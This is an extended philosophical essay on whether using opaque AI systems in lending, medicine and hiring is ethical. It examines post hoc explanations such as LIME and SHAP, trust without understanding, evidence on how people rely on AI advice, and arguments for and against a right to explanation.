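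These figures are correct but incomplete. Taken separately, low income and high debts add only 12 points in total. The other 8 come from the combination of the two, and SHAP splits those points equally between them. Someone who reads "income: 8 points" could easily conclude that low income adds 8 points by itself.

LIME can also mislead people because its linear formula can match the black box closely near an applicant's current income and be badly wrong further along. Suppose the lender accepts anyone whose risk is below 20%. Steve earns £35,000, and near that income the black box's prediction falls by one point for every extra £1,000. The linear formula therefore implies that he needs to earn a little over £45,000. But suppose the prediction stops falling at £40,000, when it has reached 25%. Steve could get the raise, apply again and be turned down again. Babic and colleagues point out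 that another applicant would get a different formula from the same model, because each formula is a straight line fitted to one part of a curve.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. Explanations of image classifiers have a similar problem. Rudin shows two almost identical heatmaps for one picture of a dog, one marking the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

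Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because if one matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. Her argument works against explanations that cover the whole model, but less well against LIME, which gives different applicants different formulas. The formula for one applicant could be exactly right about everyone very like them and still be useless as a replacement for the black box, because it wouldn't work for other applicants.

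Durán and Jongsma's objection, that the explaining method is itself opaque and so only moves the problem, also applies to LIME and SHAP. LIME's final formula is easy to read, but the lender has to trust that it matches the black box over the range that concerns Steve. The lender can check this by running more altered applications through the black box. In the example above, trying an income of £46,000 would have exposed the mistake. An explanation therefore needs outside tests too, and premise (2) still applies to a deployer who provides one.

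Explanations are still useful for deciding what to test. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some images because of the equipment used. She thinks that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this. If a heatmap highlights a printed word, that is a good reason to cover the word and run the network again, even if the heatmap isn't a faithful account of the network.

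### Whether human judgement is less opaque

If neither kind of explanation is available, the alternative is usually human judgement. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that people who reject AI because it is opaque apply a double standard. Nobody can follow the processes in a dermatologist's brain either. She can give reasons for her diagnosis, but people are often mistaken about what moved them and are good at inventing reasons afterwards. Her account may be no more faithful than a LIME explanation of a loan refusal. If we accept her judgement, it seems inconsistent to reject a classifier because nobody can look inside it.

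Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2021), arguing that in some situations, such as automated transport, people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. A good practical reason for this is that a software fault is present in every car in the fleet, whereas a tired driver is a danger on only one road. Engineers need to know what caused the fault to be sure they have removed it. This is mainly an argument for giving engineers access to the system, and it doesn't show that every passenger needs an explanation before getting in.

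Uwe Peters denies that humans and AI are equally opaque. In *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022), he points out that giving a reason often changes what a person does next. If a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because of his debts, she puts herself under pressure to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way. Even if the debts weren't her real reason the first time, giving that explanation makes them more likely to guide her later decisions. LIME's explanation doesn't change how the model processes the next application. A lender could partly make up for this by running a further test to check that the model treats similar applicants alike.

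Peters also argues that experts absorb the norms of their profession, so an intuitive judgement can still rest on reasons that others have examined. Some philosophers go further and say the explanation needn't come from the expert. A doctor may be unable to say why she sent a patient to intensive care, but her training, her hospital's guidelines and her colleagues' habits may explain it. On this view, requiring the doctor herself to give the reasons would be another double standard.

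This seems to be the strongest reply to Zerilli and colleagues, but it doesn't prove enough to answer them. Guidelines explain why doctors in general send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, but not why a particular doctor sent one patient home at the end of a night shift. People can also investigate an AI system's surroundings. Knowing that developers had trained the American healthcare algorithm to predict costs was enough to explain its racial bias. Human experts and AI systems differ here in degree, and a badly documented hospital could easily be harder to understand than a well-documented model.

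These replies mostly leave out people's long experience of how human experts go wrong. A dermatologist may miss an unusual melanoma, but she won't mistake a tilted motor scooter for a parachute, as one image classifier did. Because an image classifier's mistakes are harder to foresee, a clinic has reason to test one more widely than it would test a new colleague. This double standard for evidence could be justified even if there should be none for explanation.

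### A large gap in diagnosis

In diagnosis, humans and machines no longer have the roughly equal skill that these arguments assume. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that month, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

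If a hospital had to choose between the AI and the physicians for its emergency cases, and chose the physicians because they could explain themselves, it would give up about 33 correct diagnoses in every 100. Giving up one or two for the sake of explanations might be reasonable, but giving up 33 is much harder to justify, especially to the patients concerned, and especially when the physicians' explanations accompany a wrong diagnosis more than half the time.

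The gap doesn't establish premise (3) by itself. The cases were simulated, and a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to treatment that makes a difference. Hospitals also have other options, such as specialists or physicians working with the AI. But while critics only had to point out some advantage of being able to ask a doctor why when opaque systems were about as good as doctors, the gap means they now have to show that this advantage outweighs a large number of wrong diagnoses.

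### Whether doctors will use what they don't understand

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) give the best defence of accepting some loss of accuracy for interpretability in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They argue that a blanket preference for accuracy can be lethal, because a system helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. This is a reply to London, who had called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, and they are more likely to reject it if the algorithm seems opaque. Doctors may also have a sensible reason to want interpretability. In an interview study, one pathologist said that a tool that only points out suspicious areas "doesn't have to be very accurate", since the pathologist will examine them anyway.

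For example, suppose doctors alone get 75 of 100 diagnoses right, an interpretable system gets 85 and an opaque one gets 90. If doctors adopt the interpretable system's answer in 90% of cases, whether or not it is correct, they will get 84 right. If they adopt the opaque system's answer in only half of cases, they will get between 82 and 83 right, so the less accurate system is better for patients.

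When the gap is as large as Microsoft's, the same calculation favours the opaque system. Physicians who got 47% of emergency cases right alone would reach 60% by following MAI-DxO in 40% of cases. To do as well with an interpretable system that was right 60% of the time, they would have to follow it in every case.

The evidence for the argument is also mixed. In Copenhagen, dispatchers largely ignored a detector that was more sensitive than they were, as Hatherley and colleagues would expect. But most of its alerts were false, so it isn't clear that explanations would have helped. When Hatherley and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI benefited patients. Since then, the Swedish mammography trial has found that radiologists detect more cancers with AI support. And if doctors reject a good system only because they dislike black boxes, a hospital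 could train them to use it before settling for a less accurate one. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that better accuracy isn't enough to justify choosing an opaque system, not that such systems should be banned. Their claim is right, and it is consistent with the argument for opaque AI, since premise (3) requires the alternative that is better overall.

Patients and the public may not share the doctors' preference. Nussberger and colleagues, in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that people want AI to be interpretable, especially when the stakes are high or resources are scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same conditions. The British citizens' juries also put accuracy first in healthcare.

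Few people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey said that accuracy mattered more than an explanation, partly because the question didn't tell them how many more mistakes they would have to accept to get one. People who choose between an explanation and a stated gain in accuracy face a choice much closer to a hospital's, but they are still choosing a policy for everyone. Someone who has just been refused a loan may still want to know why, and most people's willingness to give up an explanation doesn't show that the bank can refuse to provide one.

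## Trust and reliance without understanding

According to premise (4), a deployer does not owe anyone anything that requires knowing how the system works internally. But a deployer, such as a clinic or bank, might owe people a system they can properly trust. If it does, and if nobody can properly trust a system that nobody understands, then it cannot meet that duty with an opaque system, and premise (4) is false.

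### Disappointment and betrayal

In a 1986 essay, "Trust and Antitrust", the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by the fact that trust can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time. A friend who promised to wake them and didn't bother would have betrayed their trust.

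Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about whether this factor is goodwill, commitment, a sense of responsibility or something else. A patient relies on a doctor's training but also expects the doctor to act in the patient's interest, so a careless misdiagnosis can feel like a betrayal. The ethicist Alberto Giubilini borrows an example from Richard Holton, in which a climber can get up a rock by using a rope or taking someone's hand. Only the person can betray the climber, because nobody can hold a rope responsible.

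Good behaviour in the past isn't enough for trust in this sense. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the philosopher Mark Ryan's example of a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he fears social sanctions. They can rely on him, and he could disappoint them, but he couldn't betray them because they never trusted him. Ryan thinks people should regard AI in much the same way.

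The women also have a practical reason to care about their employer's motives. If he stopped fearing sanctions, his behaviour would probably change, and they couldn't predict this from his record. A mole classifier has no motives, but it too can start to fail when conditions change, for reasons that people can't find in its record. So even if betrayal is irrelevant to machines, people who rely on an opaque system still lack one thing that knowing a person's motives gives them, a way to predict behaviour in new conditions.

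Durán and Pozzi also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whoever is trusted. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients presumably trusted her, but they were entitled to a doctor who deserved that trust. Similarly, a clinic doesn't fulfil any duty just by making patients confident in its classifier.

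### Baron, Fan and Robertson

Governments often assume that people need explanations to trust AI. Australia's 2024 policy on AI in government, for instance, recommends explainability partly to raise public trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues against this assumption in roughly four steps.

1. Some kinds of trust plausibly do require an explanation.
2. Those kinds are not appropriate for AI.
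3. The kinds that are appropriate for AI do not require an explanation.
4. So explainability is not necessary for any trust in AI that matters.

Baron defends the steps in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an interview on the Australian radio program the Philosopher's Zone. Someone who trusts a friend to look after a cat may be counting on the friend's goodwill, in which case they need some idea of why the friend does things. This supports the first step. The second step follows if current AI systems have no minds and therefore no goodwill.

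For the third step, Baron considers weaker kinds of trust. One comes from Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which argues that a climber trusts a rope by putting doubts about it out of mind. In another, which resembles giving a lawyer power of attorney, people let the system decide something on their behalf and expect it to work as its makers promised. Baron thinks a good record can justify both. Suppose someone finds an alien device, and over time it proves very good at recommending recipes they like. They can reasonably rely on it even if nobody could explain it, even in principle. An explanation would make the device easier to rely on, but isn't required.

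Ning Fan replied in 2025 that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Baron's conclusion follows from the first three steps, so Fan has to reject one of them. The first supports Fan's position, and rejecting the second would mean attributing goodwill to a machine, which leaves the third, the claim that a record can be enough. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron, arguing that the case for trusting unexplainable AI, given a sound inductive basis, is stronger than Fan allows.

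Baron seems right that a record can be a "sound" inductive basis without an explanation, but for some uses people will never have a long enough record. The owner of the alien device tastes every meal, so a bad recipe spoils one dinner and they find out the same evening. If the device instead picked wild mushrooms, a thousand safe meals would still be compatible, by the rule of three, with a 0.3% chance of poisoning at each meal. A botanist who knew what the device was looking for might rule out the dangerous species much sooner.

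Good grounds for relying on an algorithm can also disappear when circumstances change. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When patients who live near a toxic factory have unclear scans, the algorithm correctly leans towards a serious cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The algorithm may then overdiagnose people from that area, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused trouble. The error is hard to notice because a patient who recovers from unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal it.

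A technician checking that the software still works wouldn't find this fault, because the algorithm hasn't changed. A doctor who adopted Nguyen's unquestioning attitude five years earlier, with excellent evidence, would now be harming patients. This doesn't refute Baron, because the doctor no longer has a sound inductive basis for trusting the algorithm. But it means the doctor can safely stop questioning the algorithm only if somebody else keeps doing so. Baron also allows that a society that insisted on understanding its systems might be morally healthier, even if somewhat less efficient, and regards this as partly a political question.

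### Trusting the people who answer for a system

If a classifier misses a melanoma, the patient can't sensibly feel betrayed by the classifier, but the clinic has betrayed the patient if it never tested the classifier, or knew that it did badly on dark skin and kept quiet. Durán and Pozzi discuss Margit Sutrop's view that trust in AI is really trust in the people who design and develop it. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that people should place their trust in those who can respond to it and be held responsible, and that narrow AI systems can't respond to it. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), von Eschenbach similarly wants to make the whole social and technical setting worthy of trust, not just the system.

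People who don't understand how a system works can still answer for what they control. A hospital may be unable to say why a network misread a particular scan, but it can say how it tested the network, why it accepted that error rate and what it changed afterwards. If it did these things badly, patients can blame it without knowing anything about the network. An institution can also be untrustworthy even if its model forecasts well. UnitedHealth's long fight to limit what it disclosed about nH Predict gave patients a reason to distrust the insurer, however accurate the model's forecasts were.

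*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that reserving trust for people makes it harder to express *distrust* of a machine. Someone who says they distrust a face recognition system would, strictly speaking, be confused. They could still say that the system is unreliable and that they distrust the police force using it. These complaints are more useful anyway, because the first can be addressed with better testing and the second with better policing.

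Ethical use therefore seems to require justified reliance on the system and trustworthy people behind it. Neither requires anyone to understand the system's internals, so this objection doesn't refute premise (4). But a track record can justify relying on a system without ensuring that people rely on it well. A doctor might ignore a reliable system, or follow it in just those cases where it is wrong.

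### How well people rely on AI advice

London and other defenders of opaque AI argue that accuracy leads to better outcomes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also appeals to outcomes in reply. In high-stakes settings, a person usually decides after seeing the system's output, so an accurate system may not improve decisions if its users can't tell when it is wrong.

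Many experiments on trust and reliance without understanding use a collection of 1,600 hotel reviews. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports that half are genuine and that paid writers who had seen only a hotel's name and website invented the rest. People who try to spot the fakes without help get at most 62% right, while a simple classifier gets about 87%.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge such reviews, showed them the output of a system with 86% accuracy, and let them reconsider. Participants earned more for each correct answer. According to Buijsman, they got 55.5% right without the system's help and 53.9% with it. Buijsman attributes this to participants keeping their own answer in 72% of their disagreements with the system.

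Stubbornness can explain why participants gained too little from the system, but not why their score fell. If the system was right about 86% of the reviews and participants about 55.5%, adopting its answer in a random 28% of disagreements would have raised their score by 8.5 points, to 64%. For their score to fall instead, they must have switched disproportionately when the system was wrong, unless the reviews they saw were unusually hard for it.

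*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes following a system too often or too rarely overall from failing to tell when its judgement is better than one's own. In its reanalysis of an earlier hotel-review experiment, people shown heatmaps and people told the system's accuracy had similar losses from following the system too often or too rarely. But those told the accuracy were better at telling when to follow it, so in this experiment a fact from outside testing was more useful than an explanation.

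Telling people how accurate a system is does not ensure that they rely on it appropriately, though. Yin and colleagues (2019), whose results Buijsman also reports, found that people agreed with a system 81% of the time if they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they believed it was 60% accurate. Feedback on the system's actual performance made more difference, but people still agreed about 75% of the time with a system that had been right in only 55% of cases. Some of that agreement must be coincidence, since people and the system will often reach the same answer independently, but a six-point gap in agreement is a very small response to a 35-point difference in stated accuracy.

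### The recruiters

Professionals might do better than people paid to do small online tasks. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The résumés used data from an OECD survey that had measured people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a system with 75% accuracy, one with 85%, or a perfect one. The recruiters knew which type they had and earned more for choosing well.

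Dell'Acqua found that recruiters using an AI system that was 85% accurate made less accurate judgments than those using one that was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically.

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that attention takes effort. Suppose a recruiter finds reading a résumé properly as unpleasant as a 10% risk of making a mistake, and that a proper reading always gives the right answer. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter reads every résumé and gets them all right. If a better AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the recruiter stops reading, relies on the AI and gets 95% right, so the better AI leads to worse decisions.

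Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the recruiters' actual accuracy from the paper's statistics:

| Group | The AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The last two groups differ by one percentage point. Collins adds that the clearest difference was in a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and that this difference was barely statistically significant. Recruiters also read that the stronger system performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so the wording may have affected them more than the accuracy did. Collins doubts that the result would replicate.

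The gap between 85% and 74.4% is much larger and more important. Recruiters who paid no attention and copied every recommendation would have scored 85%, so those in the experiment must have overruled the stronger AI fairly often, and usually wrongly. The example about the effort of paying attention assumes that careful reading always gives the right answer, as Dell'Acqua's model does for simplicity, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Inattention is most dangerous when a careful person could catch the mistake, as when a case worker checks for a signature. In a task like predicting maths scores from résumés, more attention may just lead to more bad corrections.

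Training doesn't always help either. Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment in which 758 management consultants worked on business problems, some of them with GPT-4, an early large language model. On a task for which the model lacked relevant context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't. The gap was 29% for those who had first received a short training in using it and 16% for those who hadn't. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the finding about training may still hold, because a short course can raise people's confidence without teaching them to recognise errors.

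Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. The Swedish mammography trial is one such case. So the experiments bear on premise (2) more than on premise (4). Like the Copenhagen trial, they show that a clinic has to test its doctors and its classifier together.

### Whether explanations would fix this

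Buijsman argues that explanations would improve outcomes. But in several experiments, people's decisions improved little or not at all when they saw the usual kinds of explanation (scores for how much each input mattered, or statements of how a different input would have changed the output). Buijsman interprets this to mean that these methods don't really explain anything, because people who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case, as they should have been if they had gained understanding. That is a fair reading, but it means the experiments can't support the claim that real understanding would help.

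Newer trials show the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overruled it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations probably made people slightly more willing to accept advice, good or bad, and don't seem to have helped them tell the two apart.

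*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two more experiments with language models. In one, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In the other, 400 people received a standing warning about reliance, highlighted low-confidence words, or hints instead of direct answers. All three reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have.

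Results like these also limit the value of evidence that explanations increase trust. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. If explanations increase trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones, they help the deployer gain acceptance without benefiting the people subject to the decisions. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adds that explanations can't remove the need for trust, because people have to trust the explanations too.

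Some kinds of explanation did help. Buijsman cites two studies of explanations designed for a particular task to make answers easier to check. Users relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that provided either bare answers or answers with explanations. People who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more. This worked well until the chatbot became less accurate. They then kept relying on it as much as before, and those who had relied on it most did worst.

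Reasoning puzzles are a special case. If the explanation sets out the steps, the user can go through them and find any mistake, much as Lean checks a proof. This shows whether the answer is right, even if the model didn't actually follow those steps. Source citations work similarly. In the first of the two language model experiments, they were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, though they give no information about the model's parameters. A heatmap on a mole doesn't let a dermatologist check the diagnosis like this. The evidence therefore supports giving users a way to check outputs, which is a weaker requirement than explaining the internals and is compatible with premise (4).

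### Keeping the output apart from the decision

Since good explanations of neural networks aren't available yet, Buijsman proposes changing what the AI is used for. An opaque system may contribute to a high-stakes decision as long as its output isn't the decision itself, or something close to it. People should then be able to explain the decision without mentioning the system.

One of Buijsman's examples is a system for suspected sepsis. It suggests hypotheses to consider and laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but it doesn't tell doctors whether the patient has sepsis or how high the risk is. The doctors run the tests, interpret the results and make the diagnosis. If asked why they gave antibiotics, they can point to the results.

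Having the system suggest tests rather than diagnoses removes the temptation to copy a diagnosis, but doctors may still rely on it to suggest every relevant test. Suppose it rarely suggests the test that would reveal an unusual infection. Doctors used to its suggestions don't order the test either, and they reach a wrong diagnosis that they can explain. Buijsman acknowledges part of this problem by assuming that clinicians remain skilled at choosing tests. A hospital could check that assumption by having doctors write down the tests they want before they see the suggestions, at least for a sample of patients.

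The other main example, from Zerilli and colleagues, is a health insurer that uses AI to screen claims. If a claim scores high enough, the insurer pays it automatically. Otherwise an employee, told only that the case is complicated, assesses it without any help from the AI. Employees approve a sizeable share of these claims. Only employees can refuse a claim, so there is always a person who can give reasons for a refusal. The insurer also regularly checks the automatic payments.

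This is a good envelope because the system's only final output is a payment, so the worst it can do directly is make the insurer pay a claim it shouldn't. But the system can affect whose claims are refused. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 valid claims. The system automatically pays 900 from the first group and 600 from the second, and the rest go to employees, who wrongly refuse 10% of the valid claims they assess. The first group then has 10 valid claims refused, and the second has 40.

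| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Paid automatically | 900 | 600 |
| Assessed by an employee | 100 | 400 |
| Wrongly refused | 10 | 40 |

Members of the second group are four times as likely to have a valid claim refused, though the employees treated everyone alike and the AI refused nobody. They also wait longer for their money. The insurer wouldn't discover this by reading the reasons for each refusal, because none of them mentions the AI. It would have to compare the rates of automatic payment between groups. So even when an opaque system is far removed from the final decision, premise (2) requires the deployer to test its effects.

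The insurer's arrangement works partly because a mistaken payment does less harm than a mistaken refusal. A lender could copy it by approving safe applicants automatically and sending the rest to loan officers. It is less clear how a hospital could use it for diagnosis, where errors in both directions are serious. If physicians make the final diagnosis without ever seeing the AI's, patients may lose much of the benefit of a system like MAI-DxO, which was right far more often than physicians in simulated cases. The loss would depend on whether the system's advantage comes from choosing tests or interpreting the results.

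Both judgements can still be used when people and AI are kept independent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments including the hotel reviews, reports that people and AI are more accurate together if each judges independently and someone combines the results afterwards. A physician who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't copy it, and the hospital can use disagreements between them to identify patients who need a second look.

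### Getting to know a system

Buijsman's remedy spares users from judging when to follow an opaque system. Wood and Rebera think suitable people can learn to judge this well. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who notices subtle cues and knows what the animal is likely to do without seeing into its brain. In the same way, an operator can learn where a system performs well and which signs indicate that it is near its limits.

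The recruiters provide some support for this. Those with the weaker AI got better at working with it over time, and the experienced ones benefited most. But with the stronger AI, recruiters who had more experience of the job, as distinct from experience of the system, did worse than inexperienced ones because they overruled it more.

Handlers also learn from what the animal does, whereas many users of AI never find out whether an output was right. A dermatologist who biopsies only the moles labelled malignant sees the classifier's false alarms but few of its missed cancers, and may come to think it is overcautious. Software updates make it harder to learn from a system's behaviour, and Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

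They think that, by default, people should not deploy an opaque system if a more predictable system or a human could do the job equally well. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. A military commander who can handle the present threats alone should do so. If the enemy opens another front and no other help is available, she may hand some tasks to an opaque system to save her judgement for the rest.

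This is a problem because she would be delegating when she is least able to supervise. Wood and Rebera's examples suggest a way around it, which is to let the system act alone only against incoming missiles and drones, or only when preset triggers occur. She would then use most of her judgement in setting the limits, ideally while she is still rested, and would rely on premise (1) for much of what supervision would otherwise provide.

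Wood and Rebera would keep opaque systems away from people who lack the honesty and self-knowledge to recognise their own limits. Such people are hard to identify by asking them, because Buijsman cites research linking poor use of AI advice to people's overestimation of their own performance, and those people presumably thought their judgement was fine. Wood and Rebera hold that good judgement can't be written down as rules or fully measured, but an army could run exercises to see whether a commander makes better decisions with the system than without it. If nobody can spell out how good judgement works, then others have to assess the commander's judgement by its results, and relying on it requires the same kind of evidence as relying on the machine.

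## The reasons owed to people affected by a decision

Even if a bank has trustworthy managers and good grounds for relying on its opaque credit model, it could still owe an explanation to the applicants it refuses. If that explanation can only come from the model's internals, nobody can give it, and premise (4) would be false in the bank's case, however accurate the model is.

Steve, the loan applicant in the LIME and SHAP example, asks why the bank refused him. The bank's model put his risk of default at 30%, and the bank refuses anyone at 20% or above. Suppose the bank had tested the model by lending for a year to a random sample of applicants, whatever their scores, and about 30% of those who scored 30% had failed to repay. The bank would then have good reason to believe Steve's score.

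### What the bank might owe Steve

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations because they have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt to those decision-makers' rules. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is important enough to support a right in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, provided that giving explanations isn't too burdensome. Steve can't negotiate the bank's lending policy, and he probably can't buy a home without borrowing from some bank.

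Vredenburgh thinks people have a right to causal and normative explanations in terms of rules. For Steve, a causal explanation would describe how the bank's rules led to his refusal, and a normative one would describe what justifies those rules. The normative explanation is fairly easy to give. The bank loses money on loans above a certain risk, and a default would hurt Steve too. The causal explanation is harder. "We refuse anyone whom our model scores at 20% or more" is accurate, but Steve can't use it unless he knows what affects his score.

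The bank can learn a lot about what affects Steve's estimated risk without understanding the model, by changing entries in his application and running the model again. Raising his income alone never brings his risk below 25%, but cutting his debts to the average brings it down to 14%, well below the limit. Steve then knows that paying off debts will help him more than finding a better-paid job. He can also complain if the bank has recorded debts that aren't his.

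Buijsman points out that publishing a system's goals and performance helps people protest against the system as a whole, but not against a particular decision. Rerunning Steve's application gives him much of what he needs to contest the decision on it.

Buijsman describes Vaassen (2022) as arguing that people need explanations to keep shaping their lives by their own goals and preferences. This is close to Vredenburgh's argument, but it makes timing more important. If Steve had known three years ago how heavily banks would count a car loan, he might have kept his old car. A letter after the refusal comes too late to help him make that choice, so the bank would have to publish in advance what counts for and against applicants, and warn people when a new version of the model changes it. The bank could learn what counts by testing the model on thousands of past applications, but general statements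 would be less exact for any one person. For example, income might matter a lot for most applications but very little for those from people with Steve's debts.

Taylor (2023) points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that this kind of information can be useful even to people who can't change the outcome. Someone who knows that a health insurer refused them because of an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

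MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a short summary of a paper by Seth Lazar, describes his publicity requirement, under which people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if need be. Opaque systems may make this impossible. Buijsman explains that good results would not make up for this, because Lazar thinks people also have a claim to liberty, equal standing and collective self-government. If this applies to the bank, it owes the public an account whether or not Steve asks for one. It would have to disclose what its model predicts, how refusal rates differ between groups, who checks the model and how people can challenge it. One bank among many may not govern anybody in Lazar's sense, but a scoring company that nearly every bank relies on plausibly does, because people with a bad score have nowhere else to go.

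In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using opaque systems sometimes violates those duties. The duties concern how the bank decides, so it could violate them even if Steve never asked about the decision. If the bank has no idea what in his application raised his score, it can hardly claim to have considered him properly, and admitting this to him wouldn't fulfil its duty.

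This is a more direct challenge to premise (4), because now the bank itself needs the knowledge. How much it needs depends on what proper consideration involves. Perhaps the bank only has to make sure that relevant facts about Steve affected the result and irrelevant ones didn't. It can largely check this by changing entries in his application and seeing whether the result changes. But if somebody at the bank has to follow the reasoning that combined those facts, no amount of outside testing will be enough. That stricter requirement would also rule out much human judgement.

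### Whether this amounts to a right

Good reasons to give an explanation don't always create a right to one, because the explanation may cost too much or be impossible to provide. *No right to an explanation* argues that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Taylor accepts that explanations would help people judge whether decisions are fair and protect their autonomy, but sees three obstacles to a right to them.

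One difficulty is that opaque systems may not yield the information needed to explain a decision. Taylor proposes that a good explanation should identify *difference makers*, the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way, and doubts that people can reliably extract them from complex systems. This doubt seems too strong for Steve's loan, because the bank can test whether a factor made a difference by changing it in the application and running the model again. But as in the pneumonia example, there are too many combinations of entries to try them all, so the bank will miss some difference makers.

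Taylor's next obstacle is that people sometimes want a reason for a decision, and an automated system may not have one. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long borrowing history. The applicant could reasonably ask why that matters. A long history might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might just be more common among wealthy people, in which case using it could entrench inequality. Taylor is right that asking the system for its reason is like asking a cloud why it rained, but the applicant can ask the bank instead. Its analysts could compare borrowers of similar wealth and see whether those with a long history still repay more often. They would need good data for this, but wouldn't need to understand the model.

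Finally, Taylor observes that a right to explanation would subject companies to much more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. This objection applies to demanding every kind of explanation for every decision. It is weaker against telling a refused applicant which changes would have led to a loan, because the bank would only have to run a program it already owns a few more times.

Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to object to it, even without evidence about how it reached its decisions. This works well for detecting unfairness across a population, but Taylor admits that it is unclear how well it would serve individual autonomy. Steve, for example, can't learn from the bank's approval rates whether he should pay off his car.

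### The catch-22

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but when she starts dancing, "I don't know" is a good enough answer. He thinks it would be strange to require children to be able to explain everything they do, and that the same is true of AI. An opaque fraud detector may block a bank card without giving reasons, since the customer only has to confirm the payment. A loan refusal needs reasons even if a person makes it, so Robbins thinks that Steve should get an explanation and concludes that the bank should not use an opaque model.

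However, Robbins thinks the main purpose of an explanation is to give control to the person who uses the system, rather than to help the applicant. If the bank tells Steve that his debts are high for his income, Steve can't judge whether they are high enough to justify a refusal. A loan officer can, and can overrule the model if they aren't.

The catch-22 arises because an explanation gives the loan officer control only if the officer knows which considerations are acceptable. The officer should reject a refusal explained by the applicant's height and the skin colour of people in the neighbourhood, and accept an approval explained by low debts relative to savings and high income relative to rent. But if people at the bank already know which considerations are right, Robbins argues, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

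Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each one should have. A law school might agree to admit students only on college grades and admission test scores, and still not know which combination of the two picks out the most talented. Likewise, Steve's bank could decide to consider only income and debts without knowing that the two together raise his risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

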